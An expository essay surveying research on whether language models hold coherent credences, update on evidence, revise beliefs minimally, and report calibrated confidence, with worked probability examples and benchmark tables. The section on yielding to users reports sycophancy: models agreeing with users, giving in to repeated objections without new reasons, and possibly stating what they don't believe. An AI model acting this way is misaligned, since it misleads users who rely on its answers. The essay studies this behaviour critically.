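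This makes incoherence in a post-trained model hard to interpret, because the model may be failing to meet the standard of truth or succeeding at its original task of imitating text. To separate these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues suggest training new models on text whose coherence the researchers control. Ordinary training text is unsuitable because nobody could check it all for consistency.

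In an earlier experiment, Betz and Richardson (2023, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*) trained small networks from scratch on consistent texts in an artificial language. The language could only describe the order of 200 objects, with sentences such as "*a* comes before *b*". Its logic was that if *a* comes before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* comes before *c*. After this first stage of training, the networks' credences were neither coherent nor in line with the logic. Contradictions within the training texts therefore can't be the only source of incoherence.

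Betz and Richardson mention a possible cause, which resembles a paradox about voting. Suppose that one text puts three objects in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, another in the order *b*, *c*, *a*, and a third in the order *c*, *a*, *b*. Each text is consistent. But two of the three put *a* before *b*, two put *b* before *c*, and two put *c* before *a*, so anyone who sides with the majority on each question ends up with a circular order. A thinker who instead adopted a credence of ⅔ in each claim would be coherent, because averaging complete and consistent accounts always gives coherent credences. The paradox is therefore more of a problem for beliefs formed by majority than for credences.

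Further training on texts the networks had generated themselves, which expressed their provisional beliefs, gradually made their credences more coherent and brought them into line with the logic. The networks received no outside information at this stage, so the gain in coherence came from reworking what they had already learned. The result shows that training to predict words can produce coherent credences in a tiny artificial world, but it is far from showing the same for a model trained on the internet.

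### Measurements on earlier models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics. They asked for the probability of each event and of various combinations, then checked sums that always equal zero if the probabilities are coherent. One such sum is the probability of rain, plus the probability of cold without rain, minus the probability of rain or cold.

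The models' sums differed from zero in the same pattern that psychologists have found in people. One explanation is that both people and models shift their estimates towards 0.5. Suppose someone's underlying probabilities for the three weather events are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and each stated figure moves a fifth of the way towards 0.5. The stated figures are then 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 0.10 instead of zero. Zhu and Griffiths attribute the shift to people and models combining limited evidence with a prior expectation, though random noise in each judgment would produce a similar pattern. Larger models' sums were closer to zero, but none reached it.

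The simplest test, which checks whether the probabilities of *p* and not-*p* add up to 1, does not detect this kind of distortion. The same pull changes probabilities of 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for no rain to 0.34 and 0.66, which still add up to 1. A model can therefore pass this test while its other credences break the axioms.

Paleka and colleagues used ten consistency checks on models that forecast real events, such as elections. They counted forecasts as failing a check if they were at least as inconsistent as giving the Democrats and the Republicans a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on *p* and not-*p* for 58% of questions from forecasting websites and 52% of questions based on news articles. It also gave inconsistent forecasts for more than half of the questions when the researchers paraphrased them.

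More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, but this depended on the consistency check. On the website questions, inconsistency about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, so less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. On the news questions, the correlation for *p* and not-*p* was −0.36, so more accurate forecasters tended to be less consistent. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and some of the correlation may arise because better models do better in general.

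### Measurements on current models

The most informative test of recent models comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, which uses the law of total probability. In one problem, the model reads reports about whether a textile plant will close. One of the sources is a newspaper that may be careful or careless. A coherent thinker's probability that the plant will close has to satisfy

P(close) = P(careful) × P(close if careful) + P(careless) × P(close if careless)

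The correct values for this problem satisfy 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so that the model couldn't adjust its answers to fit earlier ones, and compared the direct answer with the one calculated from the parts. Coherence requires only that the two agree, even if both are wrong.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from incoherent beliefs. Averaging over wordings will shrink the gap between the two answers if it is positive in one wording and negative in another, but not if it is persistent, meaning the same in every wording.

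| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 |
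| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

The gaps are differences in log-odds, the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*) for a probability *x*. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The two columns of gaps use different kinds of average and different sets of questions, so models can be compared within each column, but the two gaps in a row can't be compared with each other.

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the combined one by less than 2 percentage points on average. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but apparently for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly varied with the wording, while more of Gemini's remained when the wording changed. Asking several times and averaging should therefore help GLM more than Gemini. But the intervals are wide because Potash could estimate persistence from only 83 cases.

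All seven models were nearly perfect on the simplest problems that stated every number. Such problems test calculation as much as coherence, because anyone who gets every answer right is coherent. The gaps were larger when the problems used phrases such as "usually correct" or when the target was a claim with several parts. On problems with both features, Haiku's average gap was 0.80, which is almost 20 percentage points near the middle of the scale.

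Longer reasoning was not associated with more coherent answers. The two most coherent models wrote the least, though the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show much. When different wordings of the same question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were also no more coherent, and this comparison holds both the model and the question fixed.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the probabilities models state in different conversations frequently violate basic rules of probability, while stronger models are mostly coherent within a single conversation. We would expect this if models use their earlier answers. A model that has already written "70% chance of rain" can subtract to get 30% for no rain. Its answers will then be coherent, but they tell us less about whether it had coherent credences before anyone asked.

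Haiku and Gemini deviate from the law in opposite directions, with Haiku's direct answers tending to be higher than the combined ones and Gemini's lower. Zhu and Griffiths found that the four models they tested shared a human-like pattern, and suggested that it was inherent in this type of model. Potash's results count against extending that claim to every form of incoherence in current models.

### Stated credences and decisions

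Credences are supposed to guide action as well as fit together. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (ICLR 2026) compares the probabilities that models report with their decisions in medical diagnosis. It sets out conditions under which the reported probabilities can't be the true beliefs of any rational agent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) describes a test of this kind in detail.

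GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout received patient information from four areas: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. In one conversation, each model stated the probability that the patient had a condition. In another, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The test requires only that the stated probability reflect everything the model knows about the patient's condition that affects its decision. It doesn't assume anything about how bad the model considers a missed diagnosis.

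Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of having a condition but diagnoses it in only half of them. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the others, the model's decisions reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out. Yamin and colleagues found such information for every model in every area they tested, though the amount varied. Predicting who was ill from both the stated probabilities and the decisions, rather than from the probabilities alone, reduced the error by about 15% on average for Llama and about 5% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning.

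This isn't necessarily a serious fault. A doctor who rounds every estimate to the nearest 10% would fail the same test, because the doctor's decisions could still depend on the difference between 66% and 74%.

A second condition is that as the model's stated probability of illness rises, its choices should shift towards those that make more sense if the patient is ill. Out of 16 combinations of model and area, only Llama on the fever cases clearly violated this condition. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) similarly found that models' decisions about which contracts to take on were approximately rational given their stated chances of success.

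Acting on one's stated credences doesn't guarantee that they are coherent. Yamin and colleagues also tested the models against a version of the law of total probability, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. A person can likewise act on each of two estimates that are inconsistent with each other.

*Beliefs and Behavior* adds a test that presents the same decision in three forms. A model might be told to act if the probability of an event exceeds one third, told that missing the event is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. Someone who cares only about the average result should act at the same probability in all three. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet, but the strongest models showed little of this effect. The effect need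 not be irrational, since a cautious person might also avoid bets, but that person's credence in the event would be the same in all three forms.

### Coming closer to coherence

No thinker can fully satisfy the axioms. Someone who is certain of the rules and clues of a sudoku is coherent only if they are also certain of the digit in every empty square, because the rules and clues determine them all. A person who has narrowed a square down to 4, 7 or 9 will sensibly have a credence of ⅓ in each. If the answer is 7, these credences have a Brier score of 0.67, when a score of 0 was possible. The accuracy argument proves that better credences exist, but the person has to solve the puzzle to find them.

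Machines face the same obstacle, since testing statements for logical consistency is NP-complete, as Hofweber and colleagues note. No known method solves all NP-complete problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Full coherence can still serve as a standard, as full consistency does.

A more coherent thinker is not always more accurate, as three pairs of credences show. This is a problem for the natural advice that a limited thinker should come as close to coherence as possible.

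| Credences in *p* and not-*p* | Brier score if *p* is true | Brier score if *p* is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The first pair is incoherent and the other two are coherent. Someone who moves from the first pair to the second becomes more accurate whether *p* is true or false, because the move lowers both credences by the same amount. Moving from the first pair to the third also makes them fully coherent, but it makes them more accurate only if *p* is false. The accuracy argument therefore supports only some ways of becoming coherent, and it does not show that the more coherent of two thinkers is always the better one.

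A repair that is certain to improve accuracy can still create a new inconsistency. Suppose a thinker has a credence of 0.5 in rain, 0.3 in no rain, and 0.5 in rain or snow. The first two add up to only 0.8, and the best repair raises them to 0.6 and 0.4. But this leaves the thinker more confident of rain than of rain or snow. The number of checks a model passes is therefore a poor measure of how good its credences are. A forecaster that knew nothing could pass the check that credences in *p* and not-*p* add up to 1 by answering 50% to every question.

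Paleka and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to make GPT-4o mini more consistent. Their program prompted the model with logically related questions and adjusted its forecasts to fit together. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A developer who rewarded a model for passing consistency checks might get the same result.

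Incoherence is more useful as a warning. In Potash's experiment, direct answers that differed widely from the combined ones had two to five times the error of those that agreed closely, depending on the model. This is partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be near the truth. But the warning can still be used on questions that nobody can yet check, because it doesn't require knowing the truth.

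The right response to such a warning depends on the model. When Gemini's two answers were far apart, the one built from the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Haiku. A rule to trust the parts over the overall impression would therefore help Gemini but hurt Haiku, although both models fall short of the same standard.

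## Changing one's mind on new evidence

A thinker's credences can be coherent at every moment and still never improve. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that her patient has an infection, sees his positive test result, and still thinks the chance is 30%. Her credences obey the axioms of probability before and after the test, but she should have revised them in response to the result. The standard norm for such revisions is conditionalization, the rule that a new credence should equal the old credence conditional on the evidence learned.

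### The rule and its justification

Suppose a positive result is four times as likely if the patient is infected as if he isn't. The doctor's new credence should then be

(0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) = 1.2 / 1.9 ≈ 0.63

In terms of odds, the evidence turns 3 to 7 into 12 to 7.

If the doctor sees the same result in the patient's file that afternoon and multiplies by four again, the odds become 48 to 7 and her credence rises to 0.87. This is double counting. She already knew the result, so she should expect to find it in the file whether or not the patient is infected. A second positive test could justify 0.87 only if its errors were independent of the first test's.

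The case for conditionalization, like the case for coherence, rests on accuracy. Before the test, the doctor can compare plans for responding to the result by how close she expects each to bring her to the truth. Suppose 80% of infected patients and 20% of others test positive. By her own credences, her expected squared error is about 0.14 if she plans to conditionalize, 0.17 if she plans to count the result twice, and 0.21 if she plans to ignore it. In 2006 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved more generally that a thinker who measures accuracy in a way that doesn't reward exaggeration should expect no other plan to do better than conditionalizing.

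Like the argument for coherence, this argument applies to any thinker that aims for accurate credences, but it also assumes that the thinker will receive evidence.

### Whether a model has evidence

Hofweber and colleagues deny that most present language models receive new evidence. People get evidence by observing the world or by learning from others in communication, whereas a language model by itself has no perception. Training it on images, such as those in comic books, doesn't give it any. Developers can alter a model's beliefs by retraining or editing it, but that change is imposed from outside and isn't the model's response to a reason. They conclude that norms of revision don't yet apply to these models. Norms of coherence still apply to whatever state the model is in after the change.

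The claim about evidence is hard to maintain for a model in use. Hofweber and colleagues count communication as one of people's two sources of evidence, and a user who types "I am allergic to penicillin" is communicating with the model. Many models also search the web, read documents and run code. Suppose a model writes a program, runs it and gets an error message. The message depends on whether the program works, much as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature. If the model remains 95% confident that the program is correct, it has made the same mistake as a programmer who ignores the message.

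A language model receives only text, which anybody could have made up, and a programmer reading a screen is in the same position. For both, the evidence is that a certain source produced a certain sentence, and the strength of that evidence depends on the source. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) distinguishes information that should revise a model's beliefs from information that should leave them unchanged or that the model should ignore. For instance, a model should change its belief about a price when it receives a corrected invoice, but not when it receives a second copy of an invoice it has already seen.

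Much of the text in a language model's context is not new evidence. Some of it is the model's own earlier writing. A model that has written "the meeting is probably on Tuesday" three times has no more reason to expect it on Tuesday than it had after the first time. Writing out a calculation can reveal what the evidence implies, but it doesn't add to the evidence. A model that treated every sentence in its context as a separate report would repeatedly count the same evidence more than once.

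Conditionalization relates an old credence to a new one, but a model that receives a question and a document together may never have had an old credence. A tester can find out what the model would have said without the document by asking in a separate conversation. The tester is then comparing two instances of the model rather than watching one change its mind. Whether that matters depends on whether the norms of rationality apply to changes in belief at all.

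### Earlier conversations

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a time-slice view, on which what a thinker ought to believe at a given time depends only on the evidence the thinker has at that time. A person's own past opinions count in the same way as somebody else's. Part of Hedden's case comes from puzzles about personal identity. If a machine made two copies of a person, philosophers could disagree about whose old beliefs each copy had inherited, but we could still work out what each copy should believe from its present evidence. Such copying is hypothetical for people, but many conversations with a language model do start from the same weights.

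Hedden keeps most of what conditionalization requires. He asks that credences match what a reasonable starting point would support given all the thinker's present evidence. If 0.3 was reasonable before the infection test, a model that has the test result in its context should give 0.63, whether or not it ever gave 0.3. This norm applies to a single answer, so it doesn't require an earlier credence.

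Suppose a user pastes a leaflet into a conversation on Monday, and the model tells him, based on the leaflet, that he can take his medicine with grapefruit juice. On Tuesday he asks again in a new conversation, without the leaflet, and the model answers that this is doubtful. On the time-slice view, Tuesday's answer isn't at fault for differing from Monday's, because the model no longer has the leaflet and doesn't have to be consistent with a conversation it can't recall.

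If a product stores notes and inserts one that reads "On Monday you concluded that grapefruit juice was safe", the model should treat the note as evidence, like a report from a colleague. The note should count for a lot if Monday's conclusion came from the medicine's leaflet. If Monday's answer came from the same model weights with no further information, the note adds almost nothing, because the model already has everything the answer was based on.

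The time-slice view is less convincing when the evidence seems to allow more than one credence. A model might assign a claim a credence of 0.4 on Monday and 0.6 on Tuesday, with no new evidence in between, and both figures might be reasonable. We would call a person who did this fickle. Hedden avoids this problem by holding that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence in each proposition, which is a strong assumption. Without it, neither credence can be criticized on its own.

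Wavering still reduces accuracy. Someone who alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.26 whether the proposition is true or false, while someone who always says 0.5 has an error of 0.25. But the model can't correct this in either conversation, because it has no access to the other. The advice to average the answers is for the user or the developer, who can see both.

### Changing the weights

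Hofweber and colleagues have a stronger case about retraining. In a typical edit, a developer picks a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in London", and adjusts the weights until the model produces it. This is more like hypnosis than persuasion. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that such an edit doesn't indicate who is making the claim or why anyone should trust it. They also doubt that training could have taught models to revise their beliefs properly in response to such edits, because the training text and the raters' labels are fixed and don't require a model to take in new information about a changing world.

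Hase and colleagues tested how far an edit falls short of conditionalization. They trained a small network of 83 million parameters on text about an invented world with 100,000 facts. Some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person was educated affected their likely occupation. Because the researchers had written the world's rules, they could calculate what an ideal reasoner would believe after any edit.

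The network always gave the right answer for the edited sentence. But when the edit should also have changed a second fact, its accuracy on that fact fell from 97% to 1%, apparently because it kept its old answers. One edit changed the university of a woman named Grace Stone Coates, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The network gave the new university but not the new occupation. It also failed to accept the statement that the new sentence about her education "is true".

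This network was tiny even by 2024 standards. It also had not learned, before the edits, what words like "not" and "true" mean, and the researchers tried only one editing method, so larger models might do better. The experiment still illustrates why coherence matters after a change that was not itself rational. Nobody can criticize the network for responding badly to evidence it never received, but its beliefs about Coates no longer fit together. Whoever made the edit is responsible for checking its consequences.

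Training may not always work like hypnosis, instilling beliefs regardless of how reliable their source is. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, cited by Hase and colleagues, found that during further training, models sometimes rely more on data that helps them more to predict later data. That looks a little like trusting a source that has proved reliable.

### Changing no more than necessary

Conditionalization applies to credences. The best-known theory of how to revise full beliefs is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Its postulates describe how a set of beliefs should change when new information arrives. *AGM-Bench* tests language models on six of these postulates.

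| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Accept the new information |
| Consistency | End up with consistent beliefs, unless the new information contradicts itself |
| Inclusion | Add nothing that doesn't follow from the old beliefs and the new information together |
| Vacuity | If the new information conflicts with nothing, add it and give nothing up |
| Preservation | Keep beliefs that the new information doesn't affect |
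| Extensionality | Respond in the same way to logically equivalent statements |

Several of these express the idea of minimal change, that a thinker should change their beliefs no more than the new information requires. Suppose you believe that the bakery is open today and that the number 12 bus stops outside it. If you learn that the bakery is closed, you should give up the first belief and keep the second. The benchmark also covers the Darwiche–Pearl postulates for repeated revision. One of them implies that if you learn that the bakery is closed today, and then that it is closed all week, you should end up with the same beliefs as if you had learned only the second fact.

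The benchmark has 2,400 artificial scenarios. All seven models accepted new information and avoided contradictions at high rates, but they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. Over several revisions in a row, they held on to information that the scenario had withdrawn and dropped unrelated beliefs. The reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models, but got worse faster over repeated revisions. Both date from early 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

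The justification for minimal change doesn't depend on human limits, since a person or model that drops a well-supported belief for no reason will usually lose a true one. Success is much less general, because it requires a thinker to accept any new information, however doubtful the source. This is appropriate in a logic exercise that stipulates its premises, but in conversation, a model that satisfied Success would believe any user who said that 2 + 2 = 5. Conditionalization deals with doubtful sources better, since weak evidence changes a credence only slightly.

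It is easy to teach a system to change its mind, but harder to teach it to do so only when the evidence warrants it. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tested about 30 models on premises that arrived in sequence, where a later premise could undermine an earlier conclusion. For example, someone might conclude that a lamp is on because its switch is down, then learn that the lamp works only when it is plugged in. The models generally struggled to withdraw such conclusions, and those that were good at it often did worse when the new premise gave no reason to change anything. If the test had included only conclusions that should be withdrawn, a model that withdrew every conclusion after a new premise would have received a perfect score.

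### The size of the change

A model might change its credence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured the direction and size of these changes in base models from five families. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers measured the probability a model gave each name before and after the speaker mentioned liking "social observers". In separate runs, they measured the probability it gave that remark when the speaker was a fan of each author. The ratio of these last two probabilities determines how much the odds between Shakespeare and Austen should change.

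Over 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the changes that Bayes' theorem requires and the changes that the models made was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for the largest model in the table, a version of Qwen 2.5 with almost 15 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better, but every model changed its odds too little. On a logarithmic scale, the large Qwen model's changes were on average 0.482 times as big as they should have been. In the infection test, an update of that size would raise the doctor's credence from 0.3 to about 0.46 instead of 0.63.

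These numbers may not measure beliefs, since on Hofweber and colleagues' account base models don't have any. Still, the experiment shows that a system trained only to predict text can roughly follow Bayes' theorem. Imran and colleagues suspect that the small updates are related to their evidence sentences, to which the models assigned much lower probabilities than to the authors' names.

A chat model playing poker made a different error. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* compared 1,084 of Llama-3.1-70B's estimates of its opponent's likely cards with those of an ideal Bayesian player. The 2024 model's changes of credence were three to six times too large and had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence (the correlation was about 0.06). It seems to have changed its mind by a similar amount whatever the opponent did. Telling this model to respond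 more strongly to evidence would therefore make it worse, though the same advice might help the base models.

### Whether more reasoning entrenches the first answer

A chain of thought usually adds no new evidence, so it can improve an answer only by making better use of the information the model already has. It might instead generate arguments for whatever answer the model started with.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested for this with a simple consequence of conditionalization. Someone who is 60% confident of a claim can't rationally expect to be 70% confident tomorrow, because a thinker who expected that should already be at 70%. The starting credence should therefore not predict the direction of the change. He and colleagues fitted a line,

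change in credence = *M* × starting credence + constant

and treated a positive *M* as a sign of entrenchment. If *M* is 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.8 tends to gain 0.04 more than one that starts at 0.4.

The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, opinions from a web forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. A separate model rated how confident each step of the reasoning sounded. *M* was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with a chain of thought. The average per step was 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for opinions. Instructing the models to think critically barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with the instruction and 0.075 without it.

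A positive *M* doesn't by itself prove that the reasoning was at fault. A forecaster might start out too cautious, saying 60% about events that happen 80% of the time. Her confidence will then tend to rise as evidence comes in, even if she conditionalizes perfectly, because her starting credences were wrong and more thought is improving them. He et al. address this objection for forecasting, where they found that set-ups with an *M* further from zero gave less accurate predictions. They did not find the same relation for decisions about papers, and the opinions had no right answer to check against.

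*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) tested this more directly by asking models for an immediate answer and then asking them again with full reasoning. Qwen3-8B's immediate answers to a set of difficult exam questions were wrong 52% of the time, and in 26% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer after reasoning. For a set of story-based puzzles, such as murder mysteries, it repeated 62% of its wrong answers. A much larger Qwen model had similar results.

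Reasoning therefore changed many of the wrong answers, though not always to the right one. The repeated errors don't show that the first answer caused the second. A pupil who believes that whales are fish will give the same wrong answer after a second's thought and after an hour's, because the belief causes both answers. Similarly, *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a wrong first step usually comes before a wrong conclusion, but the difficulty of the question can cause both errors.

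Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether seeing its earlier answer affects how often a model changes it. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two options in questions about the latitude of cities. They then asked for a final answer, either leaving the first choice in the context or replacing it with "xx". The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first choice was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Researchers could not run this experiment on people, who would remember their first choices.

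Part of this difference may be harmless. A model that samples its answers will sometimes switch by chance, and seeing its first choice could prevent that. But the model was also more confident in its first choice when it could see that choice. This is double counting, because the choice came from the same weights and the same question, so it contained no new information about the city.

Researchers have also tried to find when a model settles on its answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new decision in its written reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026),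 in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models typically switch abruptly from passing guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step, well before they stop reasoning. Cutting the reasoning off at that point shortened it by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

On some tasks, models settle on an answer late in their reasoning. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) cut off three models' reasoning at various points and let the models continue several times from each cut. The cut typically had to come 40% to 80% of the way through, depending on the model and the difficulty of the task, before 90% of the continuations reached the original answer. These tasks required the models to search for a solution, whereas the decision to use a tool may be closer to a habit. Whether a model decides before it reasons probably depends on what the task requires it to work out.

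Reasoning helps little with questions of fact, because a model that hasn't learned when something happened can't deduce the date. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a model whose reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. On average, wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through the text at a low reasoning setting and 17% of the way through at a high one. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a guess made after the same number of words comes proportionally earlier in a longer text. Stronger evidence is that the models repeated their wrong answers more often as they reasoned longer and frequently added invented details, since updating on made-up evidence is worse than counting real evidence twice.

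### Yielding to a user

Models can also give up their answers too easily. Kumaran and colleagues told their models that another language model had answered the same question, and stated how often that adviser was right. Suppose a model is 75% confident in its choice and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. If their errors are independent, the model's confidence should fall to

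(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

so it should keep its answer. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, its confidence should fall to 0.43 and it should switch. Compared with this standard, the models gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted them, and much more than they gave to advice that agreed.

A user's opinion is testimony, and a model should often accept it. A user who says she is allergic to penicillin, for example, knows this better than the model does. The strength of testimony depends on how much more likely the person is to say something if it is true than if it is false. A user who says the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon provides very little evidence, because people repeat this claim whether or not it is true, and it probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

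Sycophancy is agreeing with users regardless of whether their opinions are good evidence. A tester can detect it by changing only what a user says she hopes is true and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Changing only what the user claims to know tests whether the model trusts her appropriately. If a model agrees more readily about a rash when the user says she is a dermatologist, it may be treating her opinion as evidence, but her hope of being right is not evidence about the rash.

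Repeated objections also test whether a model updates only on new evidence. Suppose a model is 90% confident, and a user who is right about such questions 60% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to about 86%. If the user then writes "No, you're wrong" five more times without giving a reason, its confidence should stay about the same. A model that treated each message as independent evidence would fall to 44% confidence by the sixth and change its answer.

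A model under persuasive pressure may say something it doesn't believe. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, examined how different persuasive strategies affect six models over several turns of conversation, and as their title indicates, they measured stated belief. If a model's words change but its credence doesn't, it has broken the norm against asserting what one doesn't believe, rather than a norm about revising beliefs.

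Hu observes in *One Axis, No Brake* that when a model gives way to its peers, the change is harmful exactly when its original answer was right. No safeguard can therefore block all the harmful changes and only those, because the model would have to know already whether it was right. People face the same problem when a colleague disagrees with them. They can still do well on average by comparing their own reliability with the colleague's, but they will sometimes give up a correct answer.

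In motivated reasoning, a person's wish for a particular conclusion affects how they treat the evidence. A smoker may look hard for flaws in a study that links smoking to cancer and accept a reassuring study without checking it. In sycophancy, the user is the one who wants a particular conclusion. The model need not want anything, because there are other likely causes. Raters may have rewarded agreeable answers in post-training, and people in the text that models learn from often concede after an objection. The second cause might also explain why the models in Kumaran and colleagues' study gave in to another language model, which they had no obvious reason to flatter. An employee who has learned that agreeing with the boss brings rewards is a closer human comparison than the smoker.

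The norm against letting a wish decide what to believe applies both to a smoker who wants reassurance and to a language model whose user wants a particular answer, because neither wish is evidence about the question. But the advice that helps people follow this norm works less well for models. The smoker might ask himself whether he would accept a reassuring study if it had reached the opposite conclusion. This makes him notice his own stake in the answer, but a model may not have one. Developers can instead stop rewarding agreement for its own sake, and users can ask their question before revealing which answer they hope for.

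## Reporting confidence and reasons accurately

When a doctor says that a mole is harmless, the patient may ask how sure the doctor is and why she thinks so. These questions are partly about the doctor, so she can answer both wrongly even if the mole is harmless. She might claim to be certain when she is only fairly confident, or point to the mole's even colour when she based her judgement on the patient's age. People ask chatbots the same two questions and often act on the replies.

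### Calibration

A speaker is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. Of all the days when the forecaster gives rain a probability of *t*, it should rain on about a fraction *t*. Here are ten days of forecasts from three forecasters.

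| Day | Weather | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | Rain | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | Dry | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | Rain | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | Dry | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 6 | Dry | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 7 | Rain | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | Dry | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 9 | Rain | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | Dry | 20% | 50% | 0% |

Forecaster A gives an 80% chance of rain on five days, and it rains on four of them. She gives a 20% chance on the other five, and it rains on one, so she is perfectly calibrated. Forecaster B says 50% every day and it rains on half the days, so he is perfectly calibrated too, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Forecaster C can tell wet days from dry ones exactly as well as A, but he is overconfident, because it rains on only 80% of the days when he says 100%.

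Calibration is therefore only one part of accuracy. The average squared error, which is the Brier score for a single event, is 0.16 for A, 0.20 for C and 0.25 for B. C is overconfident but has a lower error than B, who is calibrated but can't tell the days apart. Listeners who know C's record can also correct his forecasts by reading his 100% as 80% and his 0% as 20%. They can't get this information from B's forecasts.

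The case for calibration doesn't depend on how a forecaster's mind works. A forecaster whose 90% claims come true 70% of the time would have been more accurate saying 70%, and anyone who relied on the higher figure took a bigger risk than they realized.

However, measured calibration depends on which questions are asked. Suppose a model is 80% sure of each of 1,000 answers, and 800 of them are right. If a tester builds an exam from the other 200 questions, the model will get every one wrong while reporting 80% confidence. A quiz about popular misconceptions can make people look overconfident in the same way.

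### How well calibrated models are

A model can express confidence through the probabilities it assigns to tokens or through the text it generates. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) measured the token probabilities of earlier models on multiple-choice questions. The larger models were well calibrated, though this depended on the format of the question, and showing them a few example questions first improved their calibration. Accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation across a large collection of tasks, so a model could answer many questions on a subject wrongly and still be well calibrated on it.

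Training to predict text favours this kind of calibration. If a base model consistently gives too much probability to some group of continuations, scaling those probabilities down reduces its prediction error, so training tends to remove the excess. Post-training can undo this effect. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was under 1 percentage point before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred answers, and about 7 points afterwards.

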